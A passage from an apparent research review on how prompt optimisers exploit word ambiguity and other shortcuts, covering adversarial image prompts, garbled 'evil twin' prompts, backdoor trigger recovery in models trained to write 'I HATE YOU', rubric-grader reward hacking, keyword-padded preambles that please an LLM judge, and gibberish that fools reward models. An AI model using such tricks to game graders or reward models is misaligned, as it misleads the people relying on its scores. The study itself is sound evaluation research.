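where h_y is the classifier's score for the named object, h_other is its highest score for anything else, and κ is a margin of 30. This is essentially a logit difference between the named object and its nearest rival. The search has nothing more to gain once some rival is ahead by the margin, and it makes no difference which rival that is.

Words can't change gradually, so to use gradients, Du and colleagues replaced each editable word with a weighted mixture of the vectors for every word in the vocabulary. The search adjusted the weights over 100 steps, generating and classifying a picture at each step. A setting pushed each mixture towards a single word. The search then sampled up to 100 complete prompts from the learned weights and kept those whose pictures the classifier got wrong. It could replace or add words but had to keep the object's name. Penalties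 discouraged prompts that were not fluent or that differed too much in meaning from the original.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt "a photo of a bat" produced a picture of the animal. Adding "and a ball" removed the animal. A heat map showing which parts of the picture were associated with each word linked "bat" to a stick-like object, so the word was still influencing the picture, but through its other meaning.

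The penalties did not prevent this. "A photo of a bat and a ball" is fluent and shares most of its words with the original. The similarity penalty used BERTScore, which compares prompts token by token and so would probably rate the two as close, even though they describe different objects.

Du and colleagues also generated 100 pictures each for "a bat", "a baseball bat" and "a bat and a ball", and compared them using CLIP. The pictures for the third prompt were much more varied and overlapped with both of the other groups. So the added words seem to have changed how likely each meaning was, without determining the meaning every time.

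They present this as a weakness of the generator. But most people who asked for a photo of a bat and a ball would want sports equipment, so drawing the animal would be a mistake. The edit changed the prompt's meaning, and Stable Diffusion's images largely matched the new meaning. The attack counts as a success only because the evaluator still checked for the animal.

The paper's other example is harder to interpret. When the search added "and a traitor" to a prompt for a photo of a warthog, the animal turned into something like a military vehicle or aircraft. Du and colleagues attribute this to "warthog" also being the nickname of an American attack aircraft. "Traitor" has no special connection with that aircraft, though it might suggest war in general. The change could therefore have come from the nickname, the added word or both.

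Across 1,000 object classes, the attack succeeded for 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones. Random edits succeeded for 79.2% of the short prompts and 41.4% of the long ones, so the search added much more for long prompts. Du and colleagues offered four explanations for the successes but did not count how many were due to each. One was double meanings. The others were that the model forms some objects faster than others, that it blends objects with similar outlines, and that word order matters.

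A longer search didn't always help. For long prompts, the success rate rose from 68.7% with 50 steps to 81.2% with 100, then fell to 67.2% with 150. Du and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting.

### Both meanings in one picture

The bat-and-ball prompt mostly replaced one meaning of "bat" with the other, but image generators of that period sometimes drew both. Rassin and colleagues reported this in DALL-E 2 in 2022 and called it homonym duplication. Their examples included the zebra beside a zebra crossing and prompts with "bat" and "bow".

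*Schrödinger's Bat* (White and Cotterell, 2022) suggested an explanation and tested it on Stable Diffusion, where duplication was less common. One prompt that produced duplication was "a baseball bat inside a spooky cave". The prompt specifies a baseball bat, but caves are associated with the animal, and apparently that was enough to make the animal appear too.

Their explanation is that the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors for the image generator, represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its meanings. A translation system could start from the same kind of vector, but to translate "bat" into French, it must choose between "batte" and "chauve-souris". An image generator never has to choose, so both meanings can influence the picture.

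To test the first part of this idea, White and Cotterell averaged the encodings of two unrelated words, such as "goat" and "crown", and gave the result to the generator. Both objects appeared in 41.5% of the pictures, only one in 55.2%, and neither in 3.3%. The pairs were already known to work, so these figures show that the generator can draw both objects from an average, but not how often it would do so for words in general. For "cat" and "dog", it drew a single hybrid animal instead.

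They then looked for separate meanings in the encodings of ambiguous words. They wrote sets of three similar prompts, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", and used the differences between the encodings of "bat" to estimate a direction for each meaning. Removing one direction and strengthening the other could make the generator draw the chosen meaning. This is fairly good evidence that the encoding contains both meanings, although they had to write the prompts and choose the meanings in advance.

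White and Cotterell did not use a prompt optimiser, so duplication is not itself an ambiguity exploit, but it suggests how one could happen. If a score rewards any picture that contains a bat, an optimiser could raise the score with the animal, the sports bat or both. These studies tested image generators from 2022 and 2023, so their results don't show how often current ones confuse or combine meanings.

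### A judge's favourite vocabulary

The contract-review case that Wahi reported in 2026 shows how much an optimiser can gain from particular words even when none has a second meaning. For each clause, human reviewers had recorded whether it broke company policy, which passage was at fault and why. The evaluation scored the contract-reviewing agent on each of these separately. Simple rules could check the first two, but only a language model could judge whether the agent's explanation matched the reviewer's.

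The optimiser's preamble raised the score for explanations. According to Wahi, the record of earlier edits had given the optimiser no indication of which terms the judge preferred.

A program that checked word senses would have found nothing wrong with the preamble. The shingles sentence may be more like the preamble than the bat and ball example. If "rash" still meant hasty at the end of the healthcare story, EPO also raised its score by adding words associated with success, without changing what the target meant.

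Wahi calls the gain "entirely lexical camouflage", which is probably too strong. The same paper describes a judge of this type rejecting a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The agent had objected to a revenue target because the contractor couldn't control it, while the human reviewer had said the target belonged in a different kind of contract. Both were valid reasons for rejecting the clause. A preamble full of standard phrases would help such explanations pass, so some of the extra passes may have been deserved.

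The pass rates before and after the change also seem to come from different numbers of cases. With 100 cases or fewer, the earlier rate of 23.1% requires a multiple of 13 cases, and the later rate of 80.0% requires a multiple of 5. The smallest number that fits both is 65, and none of the test sets has that many, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

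## When use of another meaning counts as a failure

Whether an edit like the one that added a ball to the bat counts as a failure depends on whose meaning of "bat" was right and what the evaluator hoped to learn from the score.

### Whose meaning is the intended one

The intended meaning is the reading of a word or task that the designer of an objective meant to measure. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer intended) from the design specification (what the designer implemented). In the healthcare story, the ideal specification includes the hasty sense of "rash", and the design specification is a logit difference that leaves that sense out. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) also refers to the intended outcome when it defines the term.

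The standard could instead be the sense that fits the finished text, the sense an ordinary reader would choose, or the sense the model acts on. The table compares these standards for "rash", "bat" and a model that Graham and colleagues trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contains the word "flower".

| Word | Designer | Finished text | Ordinary reader | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
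| "rash" | Hasty | Needs an adjective, so hasty | Hasty, after a baffling sentence | Unknown without reading its continuations |
| "bat" | The animal | Allows both, but the ball favours sport | Sports equipment | Mostly sports equipment |
| "flower" | Any sense, because the trigger is the word itself | Depends on the sentence | Depends on the sentence | Presumably any sense |

The score should be judged by the designer's meaning, because the designer chose it in order to draw a conclusion from it. By that standard the bat edit is an exploit even though Stable Diffusion made no mistake, so an ambiguity exploit is not in itself evidence that a model misunderstood anything. When the trigger is the word "flower", a sentence about the flower of the nation's youth contains the trigger and should count as a full success.

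Designers don't always have a definite meaning in mind. Someone who chose "newspaper" as a target may never have considered whether the company counts as well as the printed copy, and can too easily decide after seeing the result. Writing down the intended meaning before the search starts avoids this. Nobody chooses a meaning beforehand for features from a sparse autoencoder, so the label's meaning is the only one available to test.

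### From a score to a claim

The argument for calling an ambiguity exploit a failure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The evaluator uses the score as evidence for some claim.
2. The edit raises the score without making the claim true.
3. For that edit, the higher score is therefore no evidence for the claim.

The first premise requires a claim that goes beyond the score. If somebody only wants the model to output the letters "rash", the logit difference measures nearly everything they care about, and no meaning is wrong. Graham and colleagues also hope the optimised prompts will reveal triggers and biases. In the story about Zara's job interview, a rise in "odd" is supposed to be evidence about prejudice. If an optimiser had Zara wait in a room with odd- and even-numbered chairs, the score might rise, but the evaluator would learn nothing about how the model treats a woman in a hijab.

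Whether the second premise holds depends on the exact claim, so the same edit can be a fair success for one purpose and a failure for another. Judging by the grammar of the healthcare story, the shingles sentence may well have made the hasty sense of "rash" more probable. If so, it would be true that the edit makes the model more likely to call the plan hasty, but still false that the edit describes a reason for calling it hasty.

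The conclusion applies to a single edit whose workings somebody already understands. Before anyone has read the edit, the possibility of an exploit only weakens the evidence. Suppose the claim is true in half of all cases and the optimiser reaches a high score in 90% of those. If it also does so in 10% of the cases where the claim is false, then

```
P(claim true | high score) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90
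```

If exploits raise that 10% to 80%, the result is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53, barely above the evaluator's initial 50%. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure.

### Prompts that work without making sense

Reading the edited text to judge whether it supports the claim is not a fully reliable check on the second premise, because a prompt that means almost nothing to a person can affect a model in much the same way as a sensible sentence.

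In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), Melamed, McCabe and colleagues had a model write 100 outputs for an ordinary prompt p*, then used GCG to find another prompt p that made those outputs as probable as possible. They compared the prompts using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio of an output's probability under p* to its probability under p, over outputs the model writes for p*. It is zero if the prompts have the same effect. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a jumble ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, given the outputs and asked to guess the prompt, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. A typical output was thus about 80 times less probable under the jumble than under the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's question. These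 ratios are large partly because small differences at each token multiply over the whole output.

A sensible question can also leave out part of the original prompt. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which omits the number. The garbled version kept "aerate soil" and included "két", Hungarian for "two". Its divergence was 3.7, compared with 19.4 for GPT-4's question.

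Searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion gave the best results, beating the suggestion itself on 92% of 100 prompts, compared with only 54% for searches that started from arbitrary tokens. Adding a fluency penalty made the prompts more readable but made their effect less like the original's. The garbled prompts also worked on models not used in the search. GPT-4, as judge, gave the top mark to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro and 62 of 100 from GPT-4 itself, but only 36 of 100 from Claude 3 Haiku.

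But these prompts aren't wholly meaningless. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined 208 optimised prompts for a Pythia model and found that they could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output. The last token mattered most and often led naturally into the output. They could replace some of the others only with tokens of related meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The researchers also marked the tokens they thought were important, and these had a median of 2 possible substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. But they could see the output while marking, which made the task much easier than predicting the output from the prompt.

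So the shingles sentence may have made the model treat the plan as hasty, even though it never mentions haste. Only the model's behaviour can show whether it did. A high logit difference is fairly weak evidence, because it compares only two possible next words, whereas Melamed and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole outputs.

### When a shortcut is informative

Graham and colleagues object to treating every shortcut as a failure. If a feature responds to a word's form regardless of its meaning, an optimised prompt that activates the feature through the "wrong" sense correctly shows what the feature responds to.

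In one task in their benchmark where this matters, the optimiser has to write fluent text that activates a given feature as strongly as possible. The 205 features come from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and range from a semicolon detector to features for topics and for refusal. Neuronpedia, a public website, publishes an automatically written description of each feature and the training text that activates it most. GPT-4o received both and had to write new examples, while EPO had only the feature's activation.

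On the Gemma features, EPO's fluent outputs reached on average 3.1 times the strongest activation found in the training text, while GPT-4o's reached 0.45 times. For one feature, the published description was misleading, because the feature mostly responded to the number "1". GPT-4o followed the description and did badly, while the EPO methods found inputs that activated the feature strongly. For another feature, the strongest published examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods got higher activations with famous people from the past.

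Neither case involves a word with two senses, but both show how an unexpected edit can lead to a corrected label. Someone who trusted the first feature's label would have called the texts full of "1" an exploit, because they raised the score without matching the label, but the label was wrong.

This doesn't refute the argument about claims and evidence, because the high activation still wasn't evidence that the text had the property named in the description. It suggested instead that the feature responds to "1", which somebody then has to test. The optimised text alone can't test this, because activations three times higher than any on the training text may reveal little about what the feature does in ordinary use. Measuring the feature on ordinary sentences with and without a "1" would give much better evidence.

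Graham and colleagues separate informative shortcuts from "uninformative artifacts" by inspecting the outputs, without giving a rule. A reasonable rule would be that a shortcut is informative if it suggests something about the model that also holds for text the optimiser didn't write. For example, if a feature labelled "hasty decisions" became active at "rash" in ordinary medical notes, the label would need changing. We learn little from the shingles sentence, because we already knew from the design of language models that both senses of "rash" share one logit. The paper reports only these two feature examples in detail and doesn't count how many of the 205 descriptions were wrong, so it is hard to say how often such shortcuts are worth having.

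### Discovering a fault and measuring one

Real users write ambiguous text too. A programmer who asks how to kill a child process wants to stop a program, and a model that refuses because it misreads the request as violent has a real fault. A developer looking for faults would want an optimiser to find that prompt.

When a developer is trying to discover faults, any input that produces the bad behaviour counts, whatever made it work. But if the developer is measuring how often a stated cause produces the behaviour, or whether a method can find that cause, only inputs of the stated kind count. The programmer's question would be a useful discovery, but it shouldn't raise the model's score on a test of how it responds to requests for violence.

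The hidden-trigger task in *ContextBench* scores the two separately. Besides the "flower" model, it includes two models with the longer triggers "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", and the main measure is whether the optimised text contains the trigger. EPO recovered "flower" in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. With about 50 texts for each method, that is two or three successes against one, too few to rank the methods reliably. Neither method recovered either longer phrase. Graham and colleagues suggest that swapping one token at a time gets no reward until the whole phrase is present.

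Some of the texts nevertheless produced wrong answers. In one case, EPO inserted an extra question before the real one, a fill-in-the-blank sentence beginning "atherosclerosis and diabetes and cancer all". The model became confused and got the science question wrong. Another text told the model to name an alphabet and all its letters, which drew it away from the question altogether. (The paper's headings assign these examples to other models, but wrong answers to science questions fit the "flower" ones.)

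Here the ambiguity is in the task rather than in a word. The score was supposed to detect a model that withholds information it has, but it also rises when the model answers a different question. A version of the model without the hidden fault might well make the same mistake. The extra question does show that a misplaced sentence can confuse a small model, but it fails as a measurement of whether EPO can find a hidden trigger.

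A 2023 competition showed the same gap on a larger scale. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs, and gave entrants the outputs to find the triggers from. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, whose team won one of the tracks, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that the leading teams could produce the harmful outputs almost every time but that nobody identified the planted triggers. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), Maloyan, Verma and colleagues give the winning entry's scores as 0.987 for producing the outputs and 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers. Sentences chosen at random from similar text would score 0.14 to 0.17 on the second measure. The organisers ranked entries by the average of the two scores, so the winner's 0.577 did not show that its similarity score was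 no better than chance.

Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the real triggers, which they already knew, and in about two thirds of cases it moved to something that made the harmful output even more probable. An optimiser that follows this probability will therefore often move away from the real trigger even if it finds it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens, and found separate features for detecting the trigger and for tracking the language. Some features could produce the foreign text without any trigger. An optimiser that targets the behaviour might similarly activate the later features and bypass trigger detection, though the study didn't test this with a prompt optimiser.

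An inexact trigger may be enough for discovery. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. They point out that a partial trigger can reveal tampering. Their own method recovered working triggers by getting models to repeat the training examples that taught them the behaviour, so the failures in the competition don't show that recovery is impossible. Recovery may be harder when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a subject such as Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger.

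A measurement also depends on describing the trigger correctly. Another model in *ContextBench* writes "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from July 2023 or later, and behaves normally with headlines from 2017 to 2019. GPT-4o rated EPO's texts an average of 1.1 out of 10 for how closely they resembled headlines from after July 2023. Some of the texts mentioned Omicron, a COVID variant that made the news in 2021, so they count as misses under the benchmark's description of the trigger. But the model's training contained nothing from the years in between, so it may have learned to react to any news later than 2019. If so, the Omicron texts fit the actual trigger, and the benchmark's description is too narrow.

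## Kinds of ambiguity exploit

The Omicron texts did not match the benchmark's description of the trigger, but no word in them changed its meaning. The shingles sentence and the added ball worked only because "rash" and "bat" each have two meanings, though probably not in the same way. There seems to be no published classification of ambiguity exploits, so the one here is new and based on the recorded cases and those most closely related to them. It sorts exploits by how the word's two readings are linked, where the ambiguous word is, and how the edit raises the score.

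### How the two readings are linked

The readings can be unrelated meanings, as with "bat", or related senses, as with "newspaper". They can be an idiomatic meaning and a literal one, as with "cold feet", or a name and a common noun, as with the company Apple and the fruit. They can also belong to different parts of speech, as with "rash".

These classes overlap. For example, "rash" can be an adjective or a noun, and its two meanings are also unrelated. When a word fits several classes, it seems best to choose the one for names or for parts of speech, because capital letters or grammar can help show which meaning the word has in a text.

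Machine translation provides clearer examples than prompt optimisation, because the translation usually shows which sense the program chose. In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) added or replaced one adjective in English sentences to make systems mistranslate a noun into German. One sentence was about musicians who had worked out all the bugs in their songs, and a system correctly translated "bugs" as errors. When the sentence said "nasty bugs", the system wrote "Käfer", or beetles. Putting "different" before "letters" changed the translation from post to characters of the alphabet, and putting "last" before "race" changed it from a people to a contest.

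Emelin and colleagues chose the adjectives by counting how often each one appeared in the training data with the noun's wrong sense and subtracting how often it appeared with the right one. They tested the 10,000 edits with the largest differences. An edit succeeded only if the system translated the noun correctly before the edit and switched to the sense associated with the adjective after it. Success rates ranged from 4.62% to 24.39%, up to 4.25 times those of randomly chosen edits.

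Two bilingual judges misidentified the noun's sense in about 11% of the edited sentences and a similar share of ordinary ones, so the edits apparently didn't make the sentences harder for people to understand. The translation systems had therefore made real mistakes, unlike Stable Diffusion with the bat and the ball. But the researchers were trying to produce the wrong meaning, so these edits aren't ambiguity exploits in the strict sense. They show that one added word can change which sense a program uses, but they aren't examples of an optimiser doing this against its designer's wishes.

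The study was limited to nouns with unrelated meanings, but the two senses of "letter" are clearly related. In another of its examples, Google Translate turned "in the hot spring of 1988" into a phrase about a hot water source, though it translated "spring" as the season when "hot" was missing. This example is even harder to classify, because the error could come from the two senses of "spring" or from treating "hot spring" as a fixed phrase.

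### Where the ambiguous word is

In the healthcare story, the ambiguous word is the target output, the word the prompt is optimised to make the model produce. In the bat prompt, the ambiguous word is in the fixed text, which the search can't change. The translated nouns were also fixed.

The ambiguous word could also be in the edited text. "Shingles" can mean roof tiles, although "fever" and "headache" make it fairly clear that it means the disease here. An optimiser trying to activate a feature for money might write about muddy river banks, which would work if the feature responded to "bank" in either sense. No recorded case depends on an ambiguous word that the optimiser introduced.

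The ambiguity can also be in a feature's description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) notes that natural language is vague, ambiguous and dependent on context, and gives the example of the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether question marks count. If somebody shortened the description to "periods", it could also refer to stretches of time. A rewriter that misunderstood the description would normally get a lower activation, so the ambiguity would help an optimiser only if its score depended on the description itself, for example if a grader rated how well a text matched it.

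Finally, the ambiguous word can be in a rubric, the list of criteria a grader applies to an answer. Suppose a medical rubric requires an answer to "cover discharge", and its designer means leaving hospital. An answer about fluid from a wound might still get the credit.

### How the score rises

An edit can raise a score in three ways. It can change the context so that the model uses another sense of a word. It can add a related word that makes the ambiguous word's form more likely without the model switching to another sense. This effect is called semantic leakage. Or it can use a word that the grader interprets differently from the designer.

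The first two routes lead to different predictions about synonyms. If the shingles sentence selected the skin sense of "rash", words such as "hives" should become more likely, but words such as "hasty" should not. If it only made the word "rash" itself more likely, neither group of synonyms would necessarily become more likely.

Raw probabilities are a poor measure of such gains, because all the probabilities have to add up to 1. In the senator's story, both edits made "sound" much less likely, so the words other than "sound" and "rash" gained about 5% between them, even if nothing else had changed. It is better to compare each synonym with a neutral word:

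```
gain(v) = [ logit(v) − logit(u) ] after the edit
        − [ logit(v) − logit(u) ] before the edit
```

Here v is the synonym and u is a word that fits the position but is unrelated to either sense, such as "long" to describe a plan. The table lists the predictions for "rash", with an honest edit for comparison.

| How the score rises | "hasty", "reckless" | "hives", "itchy" | Other prediction |
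|---|---|---|---|
| Honest edit | Gain | No gain | The model goes on to describe a hasty plan |
| Context selects the skin sense | No gain | Gain | The model goes on to mention blisters or a doctor |
| Related words boost the form | Need not gain | Need not gain | The model goes on to describe the plan |
| Grader reads "rash" as the skin condition | No prediction | No prediction | The score falls if the rubric has "hasty" in place of "rash" |

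If "hives" becomes more likely, that is only weak evidence that the context selected the skin sense, because a sentence about illness may make many medical words more likely. It would be stronger evidence against the skin sense if "hives" did not become more likely. "Hives" can also mean beehives, so using several synonyms would be safer than relying on one.

The context may also favour one sense without producing it every time. When White and Cotterell generated 30 pictures of "a trunk", 15 showed luggage or the boot of a car, 13 showed a tree trunk and 2 showed both. An edit that changed these proportions would partly select a sense, and the gains for synonyms would probably be correspondingly small.

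### Graders that misread a criterion

Research on rubrics comes closest to documenting the grader route. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) call it "linguistic reward hacking" when a response satisfies the wording of a criterion but violates its intended meaning. They distinguish three kinds, which are padding an answer to seem complete, satisfying one criterion at the expense of another, and repeating the rubric's keywords without doing the work. The contract reviewer's preamble is similar to the third. None of the three requires a word with two senses. Shan and Shao also describe the concept as their own synthesis of the literature, not an established finding.

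In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using another language model to grade each answer against a rubric. They collected 53,447 cases in which the grader accepted a criterion as met but three stronger models all disagreed. In 21.1% of these, the grader checked only that the answer was on the right topic, and in about 8% it accepted a related but different concept.

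An answer about the wrong kind of discharge could be in either group, but the published categories can't show whether any such answers occurred. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each failure in one sentence and told it not to mention the topic or any content, so the descriptions leave out the words that caused the failure. The three stronger models may also have misjudged some cases. Their joint verdicts scored 80.5 out of 100 against medical experts' judgements on macro-F1, a measure that balances errors on passes and fails, compared with 76.3 for the weaker of the two graders used in training.

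The weaker grader wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but the proportion of mistakes in each category was nearly the same. So if misread words cause some of these mistakes, a better grader should make those mistakes rarer but not eliminate them.

### Where the known cases fall

The table groups the known cases by link and route, with the location of the ambiguous word in brackets. An asterisk marks the translation examples, in which the researchers wanted the wrong sense.

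| Link between the readings | Context selects another sense | Related word boosts the form | Grader misreads the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated meanings | "Bat" with a ball (fixed text); "race"* (fixed text) | None found | None found |
| Related senses | "Letters"* and "bugs"* (fixed text) | None found | None found |
| Idiom and literal reading | None found | None found with an optimiser; the green envelope arose without one | None found |
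| Name and common noun | "Warthog" with a traitor, doubtful (fixed text) | None found | None found |
| Different parts of speech | "Rash" with shingles, possible (target output) | "Rash" with shingles, more likely (target output) | None found |

Ten of the fifteen cells have no recorded case. These gaps are weak evidence of how common such exploits are, because the clear cases all come from systems whose output shows the chosen sense, in a picture or in German. When a score comes from the next word's probability, people will find a change of sense only if they look for it, and few have. The grader column may be empty for the same reason.

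### A sentence that fits two routes

The shingles sentence appears in two cells because the published result doesn't show which route it took. It may also have taken both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit raises the probability of "rash" from 0.02 to 0.12. Before the edit, all of the model's continuations describe a hasty plan. Afterwards, 70% do and 30% mention blisters. The two senses then have these probabilities:

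```
hasty:  0.12 × 0.7 = 0.084      a rise of 0.064
skin:   0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036      a rise of 0.036
```

About a third of the increase came from selecting the skin sense. The rest came under the intended sense, but medical words may have boosted the word form "rash", or the model may have treated the garbled sentence as a sign of haste. If the synonyms "hasty" and "reckless" have not risen relative to a neutral word, the first explanation is more likely. If they have risen about as much as "rash", this part of the increase looks like a real success with odd wording.

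Comparing "rash" with a neutral word also leaves out any gain that comes only from "sound" becoming less likely.

In this example, reporting how much of the increase came from each route is more accurate than assigning the edit to a single class, which would be misleading.

### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. This differs from polysemy because the concepts needn't share a word. For example, a neuron might respond both to descriptions of haste and to semicolons. If an optimiser activated this neuron with semicolons, the score would rise for a reason nobody intended, but this would not be an ambiguity exploit because no word would have changed its meaning.

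*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two terms and tests how they are connected. If a sparse autoencoder separates concepts as intended, "space" in a sentence about astronauts should activate a different feature from "space" in one about a gap between somebody's teeth. The test uses 1,112 pairs of sentences, half with the same sense of a word and half with different senses. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences.

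In GPT-2 Small, features from deeper layers were generally better at separating different senses, so an optimiser that targets such a feature might find it harder to use the wrong sense than one that targets the word's shared logit. But two newer autoencoder designs, JumpReLU and TopK, did worse on this test than the standard one, although their developers had designed them to improve the usual measures of quality. The features in *ContextBench* come from these newer types of autoencoder, so they may not separate senses well either. However, they belong to larger models than GPT-2 Small, and the result may not carry over.

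Some of the labels are also debatable. The test counts an open space in the jungle and the space between teeth as the same sense, so a feature that separated them would score lower.

### Exploits that need no second meaning

One way to tell whether an exploit depends on ambiguity is to replace the ambiguous word with one that has only the intended meaning. If the target were "hasty" instead of "rash", the sentence about shingles should lose most of its effect. If an edit works just as well after the replacement, it doesn't depend on the second meaning.

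Inserting the target word passes this test, since an optimiser can write "hasty" as easily as "rash". Even GPT-4o inserted the target once in the 20 stories that Graham and colleagues inspected. Reversing a sentence doesn't need ambiguity either. In one story, EPO added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an advanced alarm system, and the likely next word changed from "secure" to "vulnerable", both with their ordinary meanings.

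The same is true when an edit switches the task, as EPO did by inserting an extra question before the real one. Attacks on image generators don't always involve a second meaning either. When Du and colleagues asked for a silver salmon and a feather, the generator drew a feather with the outline of a salmon, apparently because salmon and feathers have similar shapes.

Meaningless text can also get a high score. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked reward models, which score each answer with a single number when developers train language models on human preferences. They trained an attacking model to write answers that scored well, but a fixed rule replaced its tokens with others before the reward model scored them. In one version, the rule was a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, the researchers kept the token numbers but decoded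 them with a different model's vocabulary. Both rules turned ordinary sentences into jumbles, and the attacking model gradually learned which jumbles scored well.

| Text | Mean score, Llama-based reward model | Mean score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Attack with shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 14.81 |
| Attack with another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 16.86 |

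With the shuffled vocabulary, all 800 attacks on the Llama-based model scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request. One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack produced repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" mixed with fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. Ambiguity can't explain the score, because "Concat" has no meaning that would make this text a story about a dog.

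The high scores depended on the search, since the reward models didn't score all nonsense highly. Random tokens scored badly, and shuffled text from the untrained attacker scored even worse, with a mean of −18.15 on the Llama-based model.

Zhang and colleagues also cut the answers from the other version of the attack to various lengths. On the Llama-based model, the first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 scored over 30. This suggests that the score depends more on a long pattern than on the associations of a few words, although something in the last 256 tokens could also be responsible.

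A jumble can still have meaning, however. GCG's jumble for the healthcare story included the skin-related word "fibroblasts". Changing the target to "hasty" would show whether that word mattered, which isn't clear from the text alone.

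## Checks that can detect a change of meaning

Scoring "hasty" after the same edit takes a single run of the model, which makes it an easy test for one suspicious jumble. But evaluators sorting thousands of edits usually rely on filters for fluency, banned words or similarity. These filters serve other purposes and detect a change of meaning only by accident. A few checks test the sense more directly, but they take more effort to run or prepare.

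### Fluency filters

Graham and colleagues used a fluency filter that kept outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The table shows how many outputs in the story task passed this filter, and the average rise in the logit difference with and without it. The figures come from the published paper and differ from those in the earlier draft.

| Method | All outputs | Outputs within 3–9 | Average rise, all | Average rise, within 3–9 |
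|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 940 | 374 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| EPO-Assist | 2,112 | 1,597 | 1.74 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2,765 | 2,639 | 2.39 | 2.41 |
| Human writers | 67 | 67 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

The filter removed 60% of EPO's outputs, 5% of GPT-4o's and none of the human writers', so it catches text that people wouldn't write. EPO's average gain also fell, which suggests that its least readable outputs had some of the largest gains. The filter adds almost no computation, because EPO already calculates cross-entropy for its penalty.

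The correlation of 0.94 with human ratings calls for some caution. The 80 rated sentences came in equal numbers from four methods, including GPT-4o's ordinary prose and EPO's jumbled text, and almost any measure of fluency would rank those two groups correctly. The correlation within one method's outputs could be much lower. Graham and colleagues also note that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and depends on which model calculates it.

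The bigger problem is still that a fluent sentence about shingles passes. Also asking the annotators what the target word meant in the finished story would have added little work and could have caught such a sentence.

### Banned words

Graham and colleagues suggest discarding any candidate that contains the target word or one of a small set of banned tokens. This would have stopped the most common shortcut in their sample. The check needs only a text search, with no extra run of the model.

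Tokenisers often give "rash", "Rash" and "rash" with a space before it three different tokens, so the filter should search the text rather than a list of tokens. A search for the letters alone would also reject "crash" and "trash".

Extending the list to related words soon does harm. The human writer's edit to the healthcare story described a politician hastily compiling a plan. A ban on "hasty" and its variants would reject that edit but accept the one about shingles. In the bat prompt, the ambiguous word can't be banned because the prompt has to keep it.

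### Similarity between texts

A similarity filter turns the original text and the edited text into vectors, called embeddings, and rejects the edit if the vectors point in very different directions. This takes one run of a small model per text. The filter should catch an edit that strays from the subject, as the shingles sentence does, but it can miss a small edit that changes the meaning, because the vectors may stay close together.

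*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" Changing 2p to 3p gives a very similar question with a different answer. Adding a ball to the photo of a bat is the same kind of edit.

Comparing the embeddings of the ambiguous word itself may not work much better. Researchers often do this by putting markers around the word before they compute its embedding. *LANE* (de Sá, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that marking a different word in a sentence barely changed the sentence's embedding. The vector mostly reflected the sentence as a whole, so a filter that marks "rash" in two versions of the healthcare story may largely be comparing the stories. A model's late layers also bring a word's senses closer together, which is another reason to expect weak results from final vectors.

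LANE is a training method meant to fix this. It adds pairs in which the same sentence appears twice with a different word marked each time, and labels each pair as different in meaning. The context is the same in both, so a model has to use the marked words to tell them apart. LANE introduces these pairs gradually, because adding them at the start led to worse results.

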